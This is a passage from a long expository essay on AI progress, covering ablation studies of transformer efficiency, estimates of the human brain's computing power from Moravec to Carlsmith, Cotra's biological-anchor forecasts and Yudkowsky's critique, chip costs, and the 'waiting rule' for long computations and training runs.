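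The table shows how much credit each estimate gives to better methods if physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate for notable models.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Credit for methods |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | 3-fold | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 56% |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 66% |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 74% |

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the improvement might come from better training data, so "methods" may be the wrong word for its source. Lenat would have called that data knowledge, and Brooks would have pointed out that people collect and filter it.

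All these estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this.

### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tested it by experiment. They first looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. In what researchers call an ablation experiment, they took a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error.

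The gains were small. The biggest, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. A newer procedure for adjusting the parameters saved 1.67-fold, a better way of representing word order 1.44-fold, and a new formula for the artificial neurons 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments during training made almost no difference.

Together, these gains were smaller than multiplying them would predict. When the team reverted four components at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results predicted 3.55 times. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, cut the compute needed 7.9-fold instead of the predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because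 its other parts don't fit the engine. Swapping out one part of a finished design therefore exaggerates that part's contribution. So the ideas are hard to count separately from one another, even before computing power is considered.

Other studies estimate the gains from better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts for each token. Including those estimates brings the total to about 76-fold, but the gain to be explained is nearly 300 times as large.

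Some inventions may save more compute in larger training runs. To test this, the team trained an LSTM, a transformer with components from around 2017, and a modern transformer, each at many sizes up to 29 million parameters. They measured error by how badly each network predicted the next token. No network can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted the part of the error they considered unavoidable. The remaining error fell as compute grew, in proportion to compute raised to a negative power.

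| Network | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer, about 2017 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the inventions since 2017 that the team tested save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

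### Why the saving grows

A little algebra shows why a small difference in exponents matters so much. Suppose that with the old method the error is a·C^(−α), where C is the training compute, and with the new method it is b·C^(−β). If someone trains the new method with compute C, the old method reaches the same error with a larger amount, C_old, for which

a·C_old^(−α) = b·C^(−β)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the saving:

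C_old / C = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the last exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with C. With β/α = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25, and a 10^8-fold rise in compute multiplies the saving by (10^8)^0.25, which is 100. (C is the compute that the new method uses. If it is the old method's compute that rises 10^8-fold, the exponent is 1 − α/β, or 0.2, and the saving grows only about 40-fold.)

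This makes the division of credit between ideas and computing power arbitrary. Suppose that the new method saves a factor of 2 in compute on a small machine and a factor of 200 on a machine with 10^8 times as much compute. The old method would then need 2 × 10^10 times the original compute to match the new method on the larger machine. Counting the larger machine first credits it with a factor of 10^8 and the idea with 200. Counting the idea first credits it with 2 and the machine with 10^10. The total is the same either way, and nothing in the data favours either order.

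It also means that researchers can measure algorithmic progress where there are no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use the same modern design and differ only in how much compute their developers use. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary modern transformers.

For the measured LSTM and modern transformer, β/α is about 1.39, so a 10^8-fold rise in the transformer's compute would multiply its advantage by roughly 1,300. Gundlach and colleagues used their measured lines to estimate the gain when compute is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023.

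| Change | Compute saved | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The balance in the second row is between the size of the network and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger networks. By their rule, 100 times as much compute should go toward a network 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that, for the same increase in compute, increasing both about tenfold worked better. The two rules work almost equally well in small training runs, but the difference grows in large ones.

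The first two rows are scale-dependent improvements, and they account for 88% of the doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, which better data might explain. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. That is less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from Moore's law over the same time. At that rate, methods would get about 16% of the credit, compared with 34% for the 2.1-fold yearly rate they find at the largest scale. (Cunningham and colleagues quote rates of 1.5 and 2.5 from the same research, probably from an earlier version.)

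The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The team's largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so they had to extend their lines by a factor of more than 60,000. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter moves the total to between 485 and 35,860. If the lines are drawn differently, the same change moves it to between 17 and 2.16 million. The team also found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Cunningham and colleagues consider it proven that recent methods favour large scale. The experiments support that for the transformer, but they provide little information about the size of the effect.

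### Good ideas on small machines

Someone with a small computer can easily underrate a scale-dependent improvement. The hypothetical method above saves a factor of 2 on the small machine, about as much as moving the rescaling step did in the ablation experiments. A researcher who tried both changes would have no reason to expect one of them to become a hundred times more valuable at larger scale. If the better method was also new and badly tuned, it might well perform worse than the other on the small machine.

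Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale and adds that some such improvements help little, or even hurt, in small tests. OpenAI's 2020 recommendation shows that well-equipped researchers can be misled too. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced the mistake partly to the small networks used in the original experiments.

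The lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, and below that the LSTM would do better. At one operation per instruction, a 1 MIPS machine takes almost four months to do that much work, and a 1,000 MIPS machine takes less than three hours. If the lines held at such a small scale, a researcher with an ordinary AI computer in 1990 could hardly have noticed that the transformer was better, while someone with a supercomputer could have. This is only an illustration, since the lines cross at far less computation than the runs the team used to fit them, and small changes in the exponents would move the crossing a lot.

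The same figures limit how much weak hardware can explain. At about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer already needed only an eighth as much compute as the LSTM. A 1,000 MIPS machine can do that many operations in twelve days, and by Moravec's figures ordinary AI computers reached that speed around 2000. Yet nobody published the transformer until 2017. So slow machines might explain why researchers would have missed such a design in 1990, but not why they missed it in 2005, when they still lacked the idea and some of the methods for training it. (The test also flatters the people of 2000 by giving them a modern recipe, and Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers were hard to train at all with the older procedure for adjusting parameters.)

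Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what can happen when methods need compute. Suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute. With T = 10, methods of quality 10 give a capability of 100, and so do methods of quality 1,000. With T = 1,000, the first give 10,000 and the second a million. In such a world, researchers with small machines could invent far better methods and see no benefit whatever.

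They also suggest that recent methods may work best at large scale because researchers expected ever more compute and looked for methods that would use it. Researchers who expected to stay at one scale would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to check them. They might instead have found ways to keep getting more out of small training runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today. If so, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show which ideas people happened to look for, and don't prove that good ideas must depend on scale.

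The decades when AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS are a rough test of this suggestion, because researchers then had strong reasons to make good use of small machines. They found methods that suited those machines, such as Dendral's use of chemical knowledge and the vision programs that Moravec's colleagues trimmed by hand, but none led to general AI. The field was small, though, and few researchers worked on programs that learned, so the test is only weak evidence of what thousands of people might have found if they had spent those decades on small neural networks.

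### How far this applies to earlier AI

All of these experiments used language models, and most of the AI programs in dispute were very different. The best evidence that the effect extends further is a 2021 speech study, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, in which transformers also improved faster with compute than LSTMs at modelling sound. But they also cite studies that found little difference between the exponents of different networks, so a new design doesn't usually bring a scale-dependent gain.

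In computer vision, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a faster rate for vision, about 2.5-fold a year, with a likely range from 1.8 to 6. The model also adjusts for the possibility that progress towards more general systems runs at a different speed. Estimates disagree this much even for one well-studied field, so a rate from language models can't safely be applied to the vision programs of 1975. In the digit-reading experiment, new methods more than halved the errors of a tiny network without making it larger.

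The SAT experiment, which used logic puzzles, gives a better parallel. MapleSat19 barely beat the much older Grasp on the 1999 computer but solved far more problems than Grasp on the 2019 one. Someone testing MapleSat19 in 1999 might have called it a slight improvement. These programs don't learn from large datasets, so improvement that depends on scale isn't unique to neural networks.

An older example is alpha-beta pruning, which often lets a chess program skip a move because it has already found a better one. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, it needs to look at only about the square root of the number of positions it would otherwise examine. A program that examines a thousand positions can then search as far ahead as an unpruned program that examines a million, which is a thousandfold saving. For a program that examines a million positions, the saving is a millionfold.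 This saving grows much faster with compute than the transformer's does.

But chess programmers adopted this method when their computers were tiny, because they could work out on paper how the saving would grow. The inventors of Soar's restricted rules could likewise calculate the saving in advance. Researchers need a large machine to see an idea's value only when they have no theory from which to calculate it. Neural network researchers had no such theory, so they had to train larger and larger networks to see what happened. This may be why hardware held back learning programs in a way it did not hold back search.

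The formula for effective compute doesn't work for many older programs, because it assumes that the old method could match the new one if it had enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that when a method stops improving with more compute, the compute saved by replacing it is undefined, because no amount would be enough. Soar and Cyc come close to this, since neither could use a faster processor to acquire much new knowledge. It therefore makes no sense to say that a later method was a thousand or a million times more efficient than programs like these.

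Whole-mind systems are harder to judge because hardly anyone has measured how they improve with compute. To estimate even a rough trend for Webmind, Goertzel's team would have had to teach the same version at several speeds or sizes and test what it learned each time. Version 0.5 was too slow to teach even once. Its results therefore give a single data point at the low end, which isn't enough to tell whether the design would have improved steeply with more compute or not at all.

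## How much computing a whole mind needs

Webmind's builders never found out how much computing their design needed. People have usually estimated the computing a whole mind needs from the human brain, the one example known to work. The best-known estimate is Moravec's 100 million MIPS. Every statement about how far the old machines fell short depends on that figure or a similar one.

### From the retina to the brain

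Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its job fairly well and had written programs that did something similar. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. He took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so he calculated

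1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He estimated that the brain, with a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying the retina's estimated 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions a second.

A computer running 100 trillion instructions a second has 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was thinking of efficient programs that do the combined work of a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

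The weakest part of Moravec's estimate may be his figure for the size of the retina. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. But the retina lines most of the inside of an eyeball a little over two centimetres across, so its area is closer to ten square centimetres. At the thickness he gave, it would fill about half a cubic centimetre, and the brain would be only 3,000 times as large. His method would then give 3 million MIPS for the brain instead of 100 million.

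He estimated memory separately. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and he allowed one byte for each, or 100 million megabytes in total. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, the same ratio he found in ordinary computers. The match proves little, since he himself attributes the ratio in computers to customers who want machines that work at a human pace.

### Deep Blue as a check

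Moravec thought chess supported his figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on general-purpose computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. A general-purpose computer would therefore have needed 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or 3.2 million MIPS, to match it. This is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov, whose brain did not evolve for chess, could apply it to the game with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue should have been evenly matched.

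However, nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's computing power were 10 billion MIPS, an efficiency of one three-thousandth would explain the match equally well and sound no less plausible. The check therefore rules out only estimates that make the brain much less powerful than Deep Blue.

Better chess programs undermine even that. By the estimate described earlier, Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 486 processor from 1994, which carries out at most about 100 million instructions a second (100 MIPS). Repeating Moravec's calculation with Stockfish gives a figure of 3,000 MIPS for the whole brain, only three times the figure for a retina. Moravec's result therefore reflected the inefficiency of 1997 chess programs at least as much as Kasparov's ability.

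### Sandberg's objection

Anders Sandberg, commenting on the essay in 1998, doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. He pointed out that the retina is a flat, repetitive and highly optimised structure, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. He also wanted to compare neuron counts instead of volumes. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and, by his figures, the brain has 10^11 to 10^12, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

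He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small. But this particular argument suggests the estimate is too large, because multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec used neuron counts in the 1980s and got 10 million MIPS.

Sandberg's second calculation does give a higher figure. Neurons in the cortex seem to form small columns of about 100 cells, which he treated as units. He put the number of columns at roughly 10^8. If each connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 nerve pulses a second on each link and one instruction per pulse, the brain needs 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS. (He rounded generously. The 30 billion cells he started from make 300 million columns, and that many would have nine times as many links.)

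Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can produce either two small neurons or one twice as large, using about the same material and energy. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty small ones. He agreed that the retina is untypical but couldn't tell which way this biased his result. The retina may be unusually efficient because it is important and has to be thin, in which case he had overestimated the brain. Or the brain may have evolved better designs because it doesn't have to be transparent.

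Moravec also rejected counting pulses, because the useful result of the switching depends on how the parts fit together. This is a good objection to Sandberg's second calculation. Moravec recalled in 2004 that his own similar count in the early 1970s had given only 10^12 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of Sandberg's figure.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most careful attempt so far is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts, including Sandberg and Hanson. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software.

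An amount of computing power that is enough to match the human brain may be more than is necessary. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) compares the problem to building a bridge across a river that already has one. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many would be enough, but a better builder might use far fewer.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
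|---|---|
| Modelling the signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Comparing image recognition programs with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical limits on computing with the brain's 20 watts | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21, as a ceiling |
| Comparing how fast brains and computers move information | from under 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 |

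Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and thinks a typical neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. Together, the synapses would then receive 10^13 to 10^15 pulses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each pulse gives the range in the table. He thinks a similar amount of computing would probably cover learning too, though he is less sure of that.

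The firing rate explains much of the gap between Moravec's and Sandberg's estimates. At one pulse a second or fewer per link, Sandberg's 10^14 links would need at most 100 million MIPS, which is Moravec's figure. The comparison is loose because Sandberg's links join groups of neurons.

The two retina rows differ by a factor of between ten and a hundred million. Moravec counted only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also adapts to different lighting, anticipates motion and signals when something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, though they may use more computation than the task needs. Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds further uncertainty, because the factor ranges from a thousand to a million depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy.

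The visual cortex estimate still involves a lot of guesswork, even with good programs to compare against. A network that classifies an image in 10^9 FLOP needs 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten images a second, about as many as a person can recognise. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that properly matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he calls the numbers behind it "very made-up".

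He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that matching a brain's abilities takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He does not seem to have published a revised figure since. His central estimate is ten times Moravec's, if one FLOP counts as one instruction, and a tenth of Sandberg's. The three estimates agree more closely than the methods justify, since the methods' ranges span eight orders of magnitude even without the physical limit.

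### Running a mind and teaching one

All these figures are for the computing needed to run a mind. Judging by language models, that seems to be the wrong quantity to compare with a machine's power when the system must first learn. GPT-3 has about 175 billion settings and needs about two operations per setting for each token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, had enough total memory to hold GPT-3 and could in principle have run it at about three tokens a second, not much slower than a person talks. Training GPT-3 on the same machine would have taken almost 9,000 years.

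In a smaller example from Carlsmith, one well-known image network uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected manufacturers to train robots at the factory, perhaps on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then copy what they had learned into every robot. But he based his forecast of when humanlike robots would arrive on the price of the computer inside them.

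Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate training compute directly in a 2020 draft report. She asked how much it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she compared this training with six things that could count as the training of a human brain. Epoch AI lists the following medians and the weight she gave to each.

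| Comparison | FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human life up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many settings as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

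The first row is the most direct estimate. Running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, takes 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' designs are often much less efficient than nature's. The last row treats evolution as a search for a good brain and assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a tiny worm.

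The three rows for brain-sized networks differ in what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. A second or so of text may be enough for predicting the next word, while running a company may require months of experience. Her short tasks last up to about 17 minutes at a human pace, her medium ones up to 12 days, and her long ones up to 32 years. A longer horizon means more data for every lesson, so the compute rises steeply. Cotra considered the horizon length the most uncertain number in the model.

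She then asked when a developer could afford these amounts, assuming prices would fall, methods would improve and budgets would grow. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In an imagined conversation set in 1988, he has Moravec use a comparison with the brain to predict general AI for about 2010, then challenges him to explain how anyone could know. Yudkowsky accepts that people will build general AI eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution. But he thinks people almost never get the date of a new invention right until it is about two years away.

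Yudkowsky mainly argues that the computing a brain uses doesn't determine how much an AI developer needs. That depends on what the developer knows how to build, and a new kind of method can change it suddenly. Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that they halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, on such an assumption, programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which beat a top professional a decade later. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers.

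This is a strong example of the problem with effective compute described in the previous section, which is that an old method may not match a new one however much computing it uses.

Cotra's defenders can reply that she asked when the methods of 2020 would be enough if developers kept scaling them up. An unforeseen discovery could only bring that date forward, so her answer works as a rough upper limit. Epoch AI describes it similarly. Yudkowsky also suspected that her dates were too late, but criticizing an upper limit as loose is different from criticizing the method as useless.

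In a second reply, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened, and that progress since 2020 has come mainly from more compute and steadily better methods, as Cotra assumed. He cites a check of her model and a later version of it against data from Epoch AI. The models predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating the improvement in methods, which was threefold a year instead of about 30%. Cotra took the 30% figure mainly from one study of image recognition, and had said she spent the least time on it.

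The error greatly affects the forecast date. Cotra's median estimate for medium tasks is 10^11 times GPT-3's training compute. Effective compute would grow by that factor in about 20 years at 3.6-fold a year, and in less than 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's date was later still because she expected growth in spending to slow. With the corrected numbers, the later model gives 2030.

Alexander counts this as a partial success for the method, since correcting one or two inputs is enough to repair the forecast. But the corrected date only matches current opinion, so it isn't yet a successful prediction. The correction also depends on the number researchers find hardest to measure. Alexander himself says that the extreme comparisons largely cancelled out, and that the average may have landed near the most plausible one by luck. Yudkowsky seems right that a comparison with the brain can't by itself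 predict when AI will arrive. It also needs a forecast of how fast methods will improve, and most of the knowledge in the final date comes from that forecast.

### Was brain-scale hardware cheap by the 2020s?

Moravec's hardware forecast is easier to check than any forecast about AI. He expected supercomputers to reach 100 million MIPS around 2008, and home computers costing about $1,000 to reach it before 2030. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the supercomputer forecast came true early, when BlueGene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005. According to Carlsmith, by 2020 Nvidia's V100 data-centre chip did about 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000.

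A later Nvidia chip, the H100, is a convenient unit of comparison because its top speed is almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s. It came out in 2022 and is no longer the fastest, but cloud companies have rented it out widely. In 2025 it cost very roughly $30,000 to buy or $2.50 an hour to rent. The table uses these prices to show what the chips alone would cost for each estimate of the brain's computing power.

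| Estimate | Operations a second | H100s | To buy | To rent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scaled by neurons (1980s) | 10^13 | 0.01 | $300 | 2.5 cents |
| Retina scaled by volume (1998) | 10^14 | 0.1 | $3,000 | 25 cents |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 1 | $30,000 | $2.50 |
| Sandberg's figure | 10^16 | 10 | $300,000 | $25 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 100 | $3 million | $250 |

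A tenth of an H100's price is three times Moravec's target, but gaming chips cost less for the same speed. In 2025, one with roughly 10^14 FLOP/s cost between $1,000 and $2,000, so Moravec's forecast from 27 years earlier was about right on speed alone. Hardware that matches Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed is still too expensive for most households to buy, but renting it for an hour costs less than most people's hourly wage.

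The conversion overstates these chips' speed, since real programs often reach less than half of the maximum. A program like Webmind, which suits such chips badly, would do far worse. Dan Clemmensen, another of Moravec's commentators in 1998, made a more extreme version of this mistake, guessing that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power at any task and concluding that the hardware for human-level AI already existed. But a chip that can be rewired for many tasks won't necessarily be fast at all of them.

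Moravec's forecast failed on memory. He thought a mind needed 100 million megabytes, and an H100 has 80,000. By his estimate, a mind needs a tenth of one H100's speed but the memory of 1,250 of them, which would cost over $37 million. He had expected memory and speed to keep growing together. Ordinary memory is much cheaper than the kind built into these chips, but slower to access. A mind may need less than a byte for every synapse. GPT-3 fits into about 350,000 megabytes, less than 1% of Moravec's figure, though it can do much less than a person.

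Training costs much more than renting a brain's worth of computing speed, so a company that can pay a few dollars an hour for the speed may still be unable to pay for the training. At $2.50 an hour, a dollar buys about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP at top speed. The simple estimate for 32 years of a human brain, 10^24 FLOP, therefore costs about $700,000. Cotra's median for the same comparison costs $7 billion, and her short-task estimate costs $70 trillion. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, those two costs fall to roughly $10 million and $100 billion.

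### Hardware first, or general AI first

By Moravec's estimate, the largest computers were fast enough to run a mind in 2005, 15 years before GPT-3. Their owners had enough hardware only if training is left out, since BlueGene/L at its 2005 speed would have needed 34 years to train GPT-3. A long gap between the first computer able to run a mind and the first general AI is therefore only weak evidence against the hardware explanation, if that explanation is about training. The gap is stronger evidence against Moravec's habit of dating AI by the price of a robot's brain.

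People who think current language models are close to general AI can argue that the hardware and the AI arrived together, as Moravec predicted. He deserves some credit for this, because few people in 1998 expected it to happen in the 2020s. However, Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain's computing power covers a factor of 10,000. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the top of that range becomes affordable about 33 years after the bottom. Some estimate in the range was therefore likely to match the date AI arrived, even if that date had been many years earlier or later.

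The models also run on much less computing power than the brain is estimated to use. At ten tokens a second, GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, nearly 300 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate. Training is a closer match. Training GPT-3 took about a third of the 10^24 FLOP that the simple calculation gives for a human lifetime, and training Google's PaLM, another large language model, took 2.5 times the lifetime figure in 2022. This may mean that broad abilities appear at around that scale, or it may be another coincidence, since the highest estimates are thousands of times the lowest.

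For people such as LeCun, who think language models are not on the way to human-level intelligence, the hardware has arrived without general AI. The humanlike robots Moravec predicted don't exist yet either. On this view, fast, cheap computers were not enough, and the milder claim that the ideas would follow soon after the machines has little time left to come true if "soon" means by 2030. Someone who accepts Cotra's long-task estimate of 10^37 FLOP could still blame a shortage of computing power, because that figure is far beyond any existing data centre. To support this explanation, they would have to show that AI systems need years of experience to learn from each long task, and cannot learn such tasks by combining shorter ones.

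## Build now or wait

Someone who thinks weak computers are holding back general AI could wait a few years for faster ones. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory, calculates when waiting would finish a large computation sooner. The paper is lighthearted and was written in two days, but its mathematics is sound.

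### The waiting rule

Suppose that a team has a fixed budget for one computer, that price-performance doubles every d months, and that the job would take N months on a computer bought today. If the team waits s months, its computer will be 2^(s/d) times as fast, and the job will be finished after

T(s) = s + N · 2^(−s/d)

months. The first term is the waiting time and the second is the running time. Each extra month of waiting lengthens the first and shortens the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

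1 − N · 2^(−s/d) · (ln 2)/d = 0

Since N · 2^(−s/d) is the running time on the new computer, the equation means that the running time should equal d/ln 2, however big the job is. The best wait is

s = (d/ln 2) · ln(N · ln 2/d)

This is positive only if N is larger than d/ln 2. The team should start any shorter job at once.

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, waiting to start a job gets it finished sooner only if the job would take more than 26 months on today's computers. Computers get about 4% faster every month at that rate, so a month's delay cuts the running time by about 4%. For a 26-month job, that saves one month, which only makes up for the delay. For a ten-year job, the first month of waiting cuts the running time by about four and a half months.

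The team should therefore wait until the ten-year job has shrunk to 26 months. That takes about 40 months, so the job finishes after 66 months instead of 120. A hundred-year job would finish in ten and a half years, including more than eight years of waiting. Waiting makes little difference for jobs near the 26-month threshold. For a 41-month job, the best plan is to wait a year, which saves just over three months.

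Astronomers used the rule. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 thesis on the vibrations of stars, cites it when discussing which computer to build next. Processors had quadrupled in speed in the short time since the project finished its parallel machine. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same formula but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

The rule also assumes that the team buys only one computer. A team that spends the same amount every month on renting computers gets faster ones as prices fall. If the first month's rent pays for a computer as fast as the one it could have bought, the ten-year job takes 45 months. That team should start at once, because waiting would only delay the finish.

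The rule can be applied to Webmind, a whole-mind project. Suppose that version 0.5 was 300 times too slow, as assumed earlier, and that teaching it would have taken a year at an adequate speed. On the machines of 2001, the teaching would have taken 300 years. If price-performance doubled every year, the team should have waited until late 2008 to begin, and if it doubled every two years, until 2014. But if Goertzel's planned rewrite had made the program as fast as he hoped, it would have been quicker than either wait, even if it had taken two years. The rule applies to a job of fixed size, but much of the work in AI consists of making the job smaller. If the team had waited, it also would not have learned how hard its design was to tune.

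### The longest sensible training run

Training a neural network fits the rule better, because developers can estimate the computing a run will take before they start. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, ask a slightly different question. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and wants to do as much computing as possible by then. If it buys its chips at time S, the amount of computing is

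H(S) · (T − S)

where H(S) is the price-performance at that time. If H grows at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. This is the same threshold as before, because d/ln 2 is just another way of writing 1/g. With a doubling time of 2.46 years for chips, it comes to about 3.6 years.

If only chips improve, choosing the best time to start gains little. A developer with five years until its deadline could start now and do five years of computing at today's speed. If it waited 17 months for faster chips, it would do the equivalent of 5.3 years.

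Better methods change the result much more. A developer usually settles the training recipe at the start, so a long run ends with an old recipe as well as old chips. Since chips and methods multiply each other's effect, their growth rates add. If methods improve at the rate Sevilla and colleagues assumed, the best run lasts 1.2 years, and the developer with the five-year deadline gets the equivalent of 27 years' computing by waiting for most of the five years.

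| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row is a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. A growing budget is a much weaker reason to wait if the developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

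Epoch AI has since updated the calculation for chips and methods together. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the limit on a run's length is 8.6 months. The length of the biggest runs has been growing by about 40% a year and would reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could plausibly fall between 2025 and 2029. The limit depends most on the estimate for methods. Raising the figure for chips to 1.49 lowers the limit only to 8 months, but if methods improve sixfold a year, as one of the studies described earlier found, the limit drops to 5.5 months.

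Developers don't seem to plan this way, though. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 training runs and found that none lasted longer than six months. The longest exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months at the time. But the average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Longer runs also didn't use worse chips than shorter ones from the same year, which they should have if developers were trading chip quality for run length. New chips come out only every year or two, so a delay of a few months usually gains nothing, and a company can reuse its chips when the run ends. In a comment, a member of Epoch's staff agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year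 to hold.

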